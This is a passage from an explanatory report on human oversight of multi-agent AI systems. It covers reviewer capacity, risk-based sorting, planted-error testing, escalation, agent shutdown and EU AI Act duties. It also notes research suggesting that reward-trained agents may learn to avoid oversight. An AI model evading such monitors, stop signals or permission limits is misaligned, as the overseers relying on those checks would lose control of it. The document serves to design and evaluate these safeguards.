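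Most of the measures below are for the first setting, where one organisation can require all of them. In the other two settings, an organisation can still apply these measures to its own agents.

### Forty agents and five reviewers

Suppose an insurer runs 40 agents that pay small claims, change policies and write to customers. Together they take 1,200 consequential actions an hour, or 30 each, and a person needs three minutes to review one. (The insurer and all its figures are invented.)

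1. Reviewing everything takes 1,200 × 3 = 3,600 minutes of work per hour, which needs 60 people.
2. Reviewing 5% means 60 actions and 180 minutes of work per hour, which needs three people who never pause.
3. Keeping reviewers busy no more than 70% of the time needs 3 ÷ 0.7 = 4.3 people, so the insurer hires five.

Spare reviewing capacity matters because work arrives unevenly. *Queue & AI* (2026) models an organisation in which tasks compete for scarce human attention. In such a queue, three fully occupied reviewers never catch up after a busy spell. If requests arrive at random and review times vary, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 90 seconds with four reviewers and 20 seconds with five. The model also includes rework caused by missed errors, so a team that saves time by reading less may have more to do later.

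The insurer narrows 1,200 actions to 60 by sorting them by risk. Reid and colleagues suggest that software handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, new or low-confidence. The insurer's agents could acknowledge a claim without review, but a person would have to approve cancelling a policy.

Now suppose that six actions an hour are harmful, that sorting sends 90% of these to review, and that reviewers catch 70% of the harmful actions they see:

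- 0.6 an hour never reach a reviewer (10% of 6).
- 1.6 an hour get past a reviewer (30% of 5.4).
- Altogether, about 2.2 an hour still get through, or 53 a day if the agents work around the clock.

If sixty people reviewed every action with the same 70% success rate, 1.8 harmful actions an hour would still get through, so sorting achieves most of the benefit with a twelfth of the staff. Full review would do worse than sorting if it caught less than 63% of harmful actions, the share caught with sorting (90% × 70%). This is plausible because only one in 200 actions a reviewer saw would be harmful, compared with one in 11 after sorting. But the result depends heavily on the reviewers' success rate. If they caught only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, 5.3 of the six harmful actions would get through even with sorting.

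Some evidence suggests that selective review can beat full review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which reviewing selected cases raised the detection rate for covert misbehaviour by about 15%, with false alarms held at 1%. It cautions that this is a single comparison at one setting.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to 20%. An AI model scored 125 actions for risk, and Turan varied how many of them went to the reviewer.

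| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | If the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue, not from observing real people. The formula also doesn't account for recovery during breaks. The shares in the second column aren't a guide for the insurer, because Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions dangerous, compared with six in 1,200 in the insurer's case.

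### A limit on each reviewer's load

The insurer can protect its reviewers by setting a maximum number of reviews per person for each level of risk. If the limit is 70% of full speed, one person handles 14 requests an hour and the team of five handles 70. After a storm, sorting might send the team 100 requests in an hour, and without a limit each person would have to review 20 with no pauses. The limit means that 30 of those requests have to wait, and the insurer can slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers.

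Reid and colleagues recommend tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one, and how often they refuse or escalate it. These figures need interpretation, because fewer refusals can mean that reviewers have become careless or that the agents have improved. The insurer can also reserve some cases for reviewers to decide from scratch, so that they stay in practice.

None of this helps for long if the agents' output keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) defines the load on reviewers as the number of items multiplied by the effort each takes, and distinguishes between lowering the load and slowing its growth. Sorting lowers the load once but doesn't slow its growth. If the 40 agents' output doubled every six months, the 5% that people review would reach 1,200 actions an hour after about 26 months, and the insurer would need 60 people again. It would then have to review a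 smaller share or limit what the agents do.

### Does sorting just move the problem?

Sorting actions by risk can seem to move the problem to the sorter, because no reviewer will ever see a kind of action that the sorter wrongly treats as safe. For example, a sorter that looked for thin evidence would have missed the well-documented storm claims described earlier.

Turan's results support this objection. On the 125 actions, chosen to be difficult, the AI sorter could avoid missing dangerous ones only by sending almost every action to a person. It may also be unclear what counts as a miss. When Turan had an AI model play three different reviewers and label the actions, the cautious one called 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. Real people might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers did.

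Without a sorting program, people have to do the sorting themselves. Someone faced with 1,200 actions an hour will skim most of them, and nobody can inspect or repeat the choices they make while skimming. The insurer can test a sorting program on thousands of old cases overnight, and again after every change. When the program misses something, the insurer can correct it once for all future cases.

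The sorter can also combine fixed rules with an AI model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends fixed rules for exact violations, such as an action without the required approval, because a model's judgement only adds inconsistency there. A model then judges cases that depend on context, and people calibrate both and have the final say. For the storm claims, the insurer could add a rule that sends a case to a person once total payments based on the same source exceed a set amount.

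It should also send reviewers a random sample of the actions that the sorter passed. This test is slow because only about one in 1,900 of those actions is harmful. At ten checks an hour, reviewers would encounter one every 190 hours on average. Planting errors is a faster test, but it covers only the kinds of harm that somebody has thought of. The reply is therefore convincing for known dangers, but for unknown ones the insurer depends on the slow sample and on limiting what the agents can do.

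### Summaries and maps for overseers

Once a case reaches a reviewer, three minutes won't be enough if the explanation is spread over several transcripts. Reid and colleagues suggest that each handoff include a short summary in fixed fields, written for the person and separate from the data the agents exchange. For the neighbour's claim after the storm, it might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
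| Objective | Decide a claim for spoiled food |
| From and to | Weather agent to payout agent |
| Task handed over | Propose a payment |
| Relevant context | Power failure confirmed in this street |
| Source | An earlier claim from the same street |

The last row, an addition to their list, is the one that gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the claim. Software should fill in the names and the source from its own records, not from the agent's account.

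A map of message flow shows which agents pass information to which others. In the storm example, a map that included shared files as well as messages would show a loop, because the payout agent writes to the shared file and the weather agent reads from it. A loop is only a reason to look closer, since agents that revise each other's work also form one.

### Testing the overseers

The staffing example assumed that reviewers catch 70% of the harmful actions they see. The insurer can measure the actual rate by planting harmful actions among real requests. Software has to cancel each planted action whatever the reviewer answers, as in Anthropic's experiment. Actions planted before sorting test the sorter and the reviewers together, while those planted afterwards test only the reviewers.

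Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying near misses and old cases. Since nobody knows the right answer to an old case, people with plenty of time work it out first. The insurer then compares their answer with what reviewers decide at normal speed.

If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. In the staffing example, that range means between 1.6 and 3.0 harmful actions an hour would get through. If the team catches 40 of 50 next time, the improvement could easily be chance. Measuring the rate to within five percentage points takes about 320 planted errors, or 13 days at one an hour around the clock. Results for individuals are even less certain. A reviewer who catches seven out of ten could have a true rate anywhere from 40% to 89%, so the insurer shouldn't rank its staff this way.

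The mix of errors matters too. If the insurer plants only obvious ones, the team will look better than it is.

Planting errors tests whether reviewers notice a bad action, but not whether they understand how the agents reached it. To test understanding, Reid and colleagues propose giving reviewers a completed job and asking what happened, why, on what evidence, and where somebody could have intervened. The insurer measures how accurately reviewers answer, how long they take, which handoffs they miss and how confident they feel. A reviewer who reconstructs the neighbour's claim correctly will find that no source outside the earlier claims supports the power failure.

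If most reviewers confidently report several confirmed outages, the insurer should suspect its records before it blames the staff. It could give half of the reviewers the new summaries and map, then compare the two groups. The comparison would also supply some of the evidence missing from the interface studies.

### Rule, reviewer, senior decision-maker

A reviewer who finds a problem may not have the authority or knowledge to deal with it. An escalation path settles in advance who decides next and by when. The insurer's might look like this:

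| Level | Trigger | Deadline | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | Payment above the agent's limit, or an agent without a named owner | Immediate | The software blocks the action without waiting for an answer |
| Reviewer | Cancelled policy, payment over $1,000, or a new kind of action | 10 minutes | The action stays on hold and the case goes to the senior decision-maker |
| Senior decision-maker | Unsure reviewer, three similar faults in an hour, or an overloaded review queue | 20 minutes | The action stays on hold and the software withdraws the payment tool from the agents involved |

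The deadlines depend on how long the insurer can undo an action. Besanson (2026) calls this the reversibility window in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules while agents work. Suppose the bank allows cancellation for 60 minutes, and someone questions a payment just after the insurer sends it. The two human levels take up to 30 minutes, which leaves at least 30 minutes to cancel. If the bank allowed only 20 minutes, the insurer would have to hold such payments until someone approved them.

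Refusing a payment by default is usually safe, but sometimes the delay causes harm. For example, a family whose house has lost its roof needs somewhere to sleep. In such cases, the insurer can make a small step the default, such as paying for one night in a hotel, while the full claim is pending.

Three similar faults may reach three different reviewers, so software has to count them across the team. Each warning also has to identify the work it has paused. Otherwise, the senior decision-maker may approve one action while another is still waiting.

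Everyone on the path needs powers that fit the problem. Reid and colleagues list stopping an agent, pausing a workflow, withdrawing a tool, undoing prepared actions and switching to manual work. If the payout agents are making mistakes, the insurer can withdraw the payment tool while other agents keep answering customers. To undo a longer job, the insurer needs regular checkpoints to go back to, though these can't reverse actions such as sending a letter.

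### Owners, permissions and shutdown

To stop the right agent, a reviewer must know which one it is. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running agent a persistent identity, linked to a named person responsible for its set-up and behaviour. If ten copies of the payout agent share one account, a reviewer can see from the records only that "the payout agent" made a payment. With a record for "payout agent 17" that includes the name of the head of home claims, the reviewer knows which copy to stop and whom to call. When an agent works for several people, the record must also include whose task it was doing at the time.

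Permissions should narrow each time an agent hands work to another. Suppose the orchestrator can read every storm claim and pay up to $5,000. It starts a payout agent that can read one claim and pay up to $250. The payout agent starts a third agent to check a receipt, and that agent can only read the receipt. If it misreads its task, it can still report a wrong amount, but it can't send money.

Narrowing permissions doesn't cover every case. The receipt agent could ask an agent with permission to pay to make the payment for it. The second agent may assume the request comes from someone entitled to make it, a weakness known in computer security as the confused deputy. The software therefore has to check every sensitive action against the original authorisation at the moment the agent takes it.

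Checking an agent's authority just before it acts also catches any changes to that authority since the task began. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

When someone stops an orchestrator, the stop signal should reach every sub-agent it has started, and any agents those sub-agents have started. This fails if an agent in the chain has crashed and can't pass the signal on, so time limits serve as a backup. If the insurer's agents expire after 30 minutes, one that doesn't receive the signal can take at most 15 more actions at the usual rate.

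The software around the agent has to enforce the limit, and an agent without a running parent shouldn't be able to renew itself or start a successor. Reid and colleagues add caps on how many sub-agents there can be and how much they can spend. The insurer also needs a complete list of its agents, which OpenAI apparently lacked in July.

### Which measures have been tested?

Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms and online marketplaces, which mostly kept customer-facing agents safe by giving them little freedom. The agents turned documents into structured data or answered questions from a handbook. Many of the more ambitious systems never got past the trial stage, because risk assessors wouldn't approve behaviour they couldn't predict.

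The report describes what companies do, but not how well it works. It cites insurance and payment systems but doesn't give the share of errors their overseers catch, and none of its examples comes from health care. Allianz's published figures, quoted earlier, concern speed and automation. The evidence for the individual measures comes mostly from experiments and simulations.

| Measure | Best evidence in the work discussed here |
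|---|---|
| Reviewing selected actions | One comparison on covert misbehaviour, and Turan's simulation |
| Limiting reviewers' load | Turan's simulation, and the declining refusals among Anthropic's testers |
| Automatic rules that block actions | Besanson's simulated purchasing task |
| Planted errors | Anthropic's experiment, which measured attention but not whether testing improves it |
| Summaries, message maps and reconstruction tests | Expert judgement |
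| Named owners, narrowing permissions, shutdown and time limits | Expert judgement, supported by established practice in computer security |
| Escalation levels and deadlines | Expert judgement |

Besanson compared a design that checks rules before, during and after each action with four other approaches, such as auditing afterwards. In 50 simulated runs, the design let through no violations of strict rules. That is close to true by definition, because a rule that describes violations exactly and always works will stop them all. The more useful result was that violations got through again when Besanson added errors to the rules and their enforcement. The insurer's automatic rules can only catch bad payments that fit its description, and a real insurer can't describe every one.

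### When other organisations' agents are involved

Companies tend to plan for their own AI agents and forget about everyone else's, Rob Price, co-founder of the multi-agent platform Futuria, argued at a London conference in September 2026, according to Mondaq. He asked how businesses would protect themselves "when other organisations are using AI agents".

Organisations that share rules can write some of the protection into a contract. The insurer's agent may use "authorised" to mean that a payment can go out, while the repair company's agent uses it to mean that work can start. The contract can define the term, require joint tests and specify who settles disputes. Before a deal becomes binding, both agents can enter the job, price and date in fixed fields, and a cancellation period gives people time to object. Without that period, the insurer would need the repair company's cooperation,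 or a lawyer, to undo the deal.

To trace failures across companies, Reid and colleagues propose a shared log in which each company signs its agents' entries and nobody can change them unnoticed. A signature shows that the company stands by the entry, but not that the entry is true.

Some patterns are visible only across companies. For example, a fraudulent repairer might send each insurer only a few invoices. Banks have already tried looking for such patterns together. In a 2025 trial by the payment network Swift, 13 banks shared patterns, but not customer data, to detect fraud.

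Without shared rules, the insurer has two options. It can give its agents few tools and narrow tasks, treat everything they receive as untrusted, and cap how much any unknown agent can cost it. This suits routine enquiries, but agents this restricted can't negotiate much. Or it can use more capable agents that deal only with others following the same voluntary standards.

The second option depends on infrastructure that barely exists. Mastercard launched a payment service in Australia in January 2026 that lets merchants and banks recognise when an agent has made a purchase, but no widely trusted body issues identities to agents in general. Without such identities, one party can pose as many different ones. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people.

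Nobody can order a shutdown across the open internet either. If a faulty tool spreads through several platforms, each operator can remove it only from its own platform. Reid and colleagues found no body that could coordinate the operators or protect them legally if they interrupted one another's business. They describe this gap for policymakers but don't recommend a law to fill it.

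## What European law asks of the human overseer

Reid and colleagues' measures are voluntary for an insurer in Australia, but the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) will make human oversight a legal duty for companies that make or use certain AI systems. The duty, set out in Article 14, covers only high-risk systems, which are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, and systems intended for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or evaluating students.

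Most of the multi-agent systems described so far would fall outside Annex III. It covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not payments for spoiled food, and it doesn't list software development. It does cover systems that screen job applicants.

### Five abilities and two sets of duties

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system (or has it developed) and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Under *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, the provider has to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people assigned to that job must be able to:

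- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

This list covers most of what an overseer needs to know, see and change. Article 14 also requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it sets no time limit for noticing a fault or stopping the system. The duty to stay aware of automation bias is also rather weak, because a reviewer who knows about the bias can still approve the fiftieth prompt without checking it.

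The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Builds in the measures that are technically feasible, and identifies any that the deployer has to carry out | Assigns people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) |
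| Operation | Supplies instructions for use | Follows them and monitors the system; suspends use and reports if the system appears to present a risk |
| Logs | Makes the system record events automatically (Article 12), and keeps the logs it controls (Article 19) | Keeps the logs it controls (Article 26) |

Providers and deployers must both keep their logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The division of duties makes sense, since only the provider can build a stop function and only the deployer can staff a review desk. But Article 26 sets no limit on how many cases one person may handle. Even with an excellent review screen from the provider, a deployer could have one trained employee review thousands of decisions a day. A regulator or court would have to decide whether that employee has the "necessary support".

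### When the duties begin

These duties were meant to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including those used in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards are ready. It adds that a system on the market before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

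So a recruitment system that goes on sale in November 2027 could remain outside Article 14 for years. This exception is hard to apply to agents, because a provider may replace the underlying model every few months, and someone will have to decide whether a new model in the same software is a significant change in design. An agent's behaviour can also change as it adds to its memory, even if its design stays the same.

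### Four agents fill a vacancy

Suppose an employer uses four agents to hire warehouse managers. A search agent finds 2,000 people on professional networks and in a database of CVs. A screening agent removes 1,800 of them, and a ranking agent puts the remaining 200 in order. A writing agent invites the top 20 to an interview and sends the other 180 a rejection. Before the messages go out, a recruiter approves the list of 20. (The employer and its figures are invented.)

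The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) mostly rule out treating some of the employer's agents as too minor to count as high-risk. If several AI systems together materially influence a decision about a person, the guidelines treat them as one system, and they explicitly extend this to agents that coordinate through linked actions. A provider therefore can't avoid the duties by splitting a high-risk task into parts that look harmless. The guidelines also list searching for candidates and ranking them as separate examples of high-risk uses.

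The writing agent is the least clear case. Purely procedural functions can be exempt if they are separable and don't feed into the decision. An agent that only sends letters the recruiter has approved might be exempt. If it also asks candidates about their experience and passes the answers to the ranking agent, it is part of the high-risk system.

The recruiter's approval doesn't change the classification. According to the guidelines, human involvement can't change what a system is for, so a provider can't make a ranking tool low-risk by requiring a person to sign off on the ranking. The Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, and adding it doesn't remove the other duties.

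### The 1,800 people the recruiter never sees

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret and override its output. If the four agents count as one system, the employer could say its output is the list of 20 names. The recruiter can read those 20 CVs carefully and still miss the most serious fault.

Suppose the screening agent treats any gap in employment as a sign of unreliability and wrongly removes 90 people before the ranking stage, many of whom had stopped work to look after children. The list of 20 may contain only good candidates, so nothing on it would make the recruiter suspicious. Many of those removed never applied and may not know that anyone considered them, so few will complain. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to such a system, but a general notice wouldn't explain why the agent had removed them.

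The guidelines support a broader reading of "output". They treat analysis that affects who reaches a later stage as a form of filtering, which is itself a high-risk use. The recruiter would then need to be able to examine and correct the screening agent's removals as well. She could start with a random sample:

1. Wrongly removed people make up 90 of the 1,800, or 5%.
2. The chance that 60 randomly chosen removals include none of them is about 0.95⁶⁰, or 5%.
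3. A sample of 60 therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

This only works if the recruiter recognises a wrongly removed candidate when she reads the CV. She then needs the logs to find the others. Article 12 requires enough traceability for the system's purpose, but doesn't say that several agents' logs must use the same reference number for each person. Without a shared number, she might be unable to follow a candidate from search to rejection, even if each agent's log is complete. With one, and a recorded reason for each removal, she could list within minutes everyone the agent removed for a gap in employment.

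The six-month minimum can also be too short. If the 90 removals happen in January and somebody notices the pattern in September, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the logs.

### Stopping the letters

Suppose the recruiter spots the pattern just after approving the list and presses a stop button that controls only the ranking agent. The writing agent keeps sending the 180 rejections already in its queue. To bring the whole system to a safe state, a stop has to reach all four agents and any messages or tasks still waiting.

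"Safe state" also needs a definition that suits the system. For a lift, it might mean standing still with the doors open. For this system, it could mean that no messages are sent, nobody loses their place, and people who already have interviews keep them. If the closing date passes while the system is stopped, the employer should extend it.

Stopping is only one of the powers in Article 14, and the others do different things here:

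| Power | What the recruiter does |
|---|---|
| Disregard | Ignores the ranking and reads all 200 CVs |
| Override | Adds the candidate ranked 150th to the interview list |
| Reverse | Reopens the application of somebody the system has rejected |
| Stop | Halts all four agents and holds the unsent letters |

Reversal is the least reliable of the overseer's powers. The recruiter can reopen an application, but the rejected candidate may have accepted another job by then. Waiting a day between approving a rejection and sending it would barely inconvenience the employer and would give the recruiter time to use the other powers.

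### When each agent has a different supplier

The guidelines are clearer about what counts as the system than about who is responsible for it. If a software company buys the four agents, connects them and sells the result under its own name, it is the provider of the whole system. Article 25 requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The company could use that agreement to find out how the screening agent decides whom to remove.

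If the employer buys the agents separately and connects them itself, no supplier has designed the combination or planned how to stop it. The employer may then be both provider and deployer, in which case it must design the oversight as well as staff it. The European Commission notes in the general part of its guidelines that a deployer can take on a provider's obligations by changing a system's intended purpose, for example by turning a general-purpose assistant into a recruitment tool. A supplier that markets such an assistant for recruitment can't protect itself just by excluding that use in its terms of service.

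A third possibility is that the employer hires a recruitment agency, which uses the agents on its behalf. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) describes separate Commission guidelines on labelling AI content. Under those guidelines, a company that only commissions an advertising agency isn't a deployer, but it probably becomes one if it selects the tools or directs how the agency uses them. If regulators apply the same reasoning to recruitment, an employer that sets the screening criteria could share the duty to oversee the screening.

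The Commission's existing guidelines came out in May 2026, though Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called them draft guidance in November. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission is preparing further guidelines on responsibility along the supply chain, and others on how to meet the high-risk requirements.

### A standard without tested measures

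If a company follows a harmonised standard, regulators presume that it meets the corresponding part of the Act. The first such standard to be officially recognised covers quality management, not oversight, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

The draft standard prEN 18229-1 was originally going to cover human oversight, logging and transparency. The European standards bodies sent out a version for comment in May, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), that covers only logging. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute published that draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August, with a comment period until 7 October.

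No heading in the oversight draft mentions agents, but several address problems that Article 14 leaves open, including how quickly people must react, overload, and cases where real-time intervention isn't technically feasible. DIN also lists a section on testing for automation bias, which would go further than the Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of it.

The draft of an international document, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was also open for comment until 16 February 2026. Following it wouldn't by itself create a presumption of compliance with European law.

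There is little official guidance specifically on agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the rules for AI systems and models already cover agents, but calls the Commission's thinking "only preliminary". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, think the Act's requirements apply well enough in principle, but are concerned about how a company could meet them in practice. An agent trained by reward may learn to avoid oversight, and its behaviour may drift once it is in use. They conclude that a high-risk agent system can't currently comply if its provider can't trace that drift. They recommend that providers start with a complete list of the agents' external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

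For the same reason, the standard is hard to write. A standard for brakes can require a stopping distance, because engineers know how to measure one and which designs achieve it. Nobody has yet tested human oversight measures for multi-agent systems in a comparable way, so a standard can require a stop button and a trained overseer, but it can't cite a design that has been shown to let one recruiter supervise four agents. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies a similar difficulty for AI systems in general, the lack of a clear standard for when oversight is "truly effective".

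One way around this would be to standardise the test instead of the design. Each provider would have to test people like the intended users on planted errors and show how many they catch. Nobody would need to know the best interface in advance, but regulators would still have to choose a pass mark and the mix of errors.

### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher at the University of Michigan, objects to this kind of law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, compared their expectations with research on what people can do, and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies rely on.

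In Green's view, such policies do harm as well as failing to help. A government can adopt a flawed algorithm and point to the human overseer as the safeguard, which makes the algorithm seem more acceptable than it is. When the algorithm causes harm, the overseer is easy to blame, although other people chose the algorithm and designed the overseer's job. In the recruitment example, the employer could tell a rejected candidate that a person makes every decision, which would be formally true even though the recruiter never saw the candidate's name.

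Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all for that decision and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case.

His evidence comes from government algorithms that mostly give a person a score or recommendation. The objection is probably stronger for agents, because they take many steps before anyone sees a result. However, removing the duty wouldn't make people better at supervising, and it would give providers less reason to build stop functions or explain their systems' output. A recruiter with a working stop button can still keep 180 letters from being sent after someone else finds the fault. Regulators can also question a named overseer, and candidates can appeal to them.

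The Act avoids part of Green's objection because a high-risk system with a human reviewer must still meet the other requirements, such as managing risks and checking data quality. Article 14 treats oversight as particularly important for risks that remain despite those requirements, so oversight isn't supposed to make up for a badly designed system.

The rest depends on how regulators interpret "effectively overseen". If they require evidence that people catch faults, a provider whose recruiters can't supervise the four agents would have to redesign the system or keep it off the market, which would be close to Green's proposal. If they accept a stop button, a manual and a training certificate, the law would give companies the cover he describes. The draft standard's section on automation-bias testing is encouraging, but a test of one bias wouldn't show that recruiters understand how four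 agents reached a decision.

### Singapore's checkpoints and NIST's standards work

Two governments have taken non-binding approaches designed specifically for agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what agents can do before deploying them, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly.

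The following month, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative, a programme for developing standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. It doesn't give organisations a finished set of rules. The questions NIST put to industry in early 2026 are the clearest sign of its direction.

| | Singapore's framework | NIST's early work on agents |
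|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Human approval at defined points, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions | Asks how human approval of consequential actions could make agents more secure |
| Monitoring | Testing before release, gradual rollout, then continuous monitoring with alerts; audits of whether human oversight works | Asks how to monitor the environments where agents work, and how to undo unwanted actions |
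| Accountability | Responsibilities divided among developers, deployers, users and teams within an organisation | Asks how to identify agents, keep verifiable records and link actions to the person who authorised them |

Singapore's framework is more specific than Article 14 about where to put the human. Under it, a person would approve the recruitment system's rejections as well as its invitations before they are sent, because a rejection can cost someone a job. The framework also recommends checking whether overseers are effective, which Article 14 covers largely through the word "effectively". But Singapore's framework is voluntary, whereas breaches of the European Act can lead to fines. Legal 500 puts the maximum, for prohibited practices, at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

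NIST's work gives employers the least direct guidance, but it could help with the case that European law handles least well, in which an employer connects four suppliers' agents itself. If every agent had a verifiable identity and recorded who had authorised each action, the recruiter could find out which supplier's agent had removed a candidate, but only if she first noticed that the candidate was missing.
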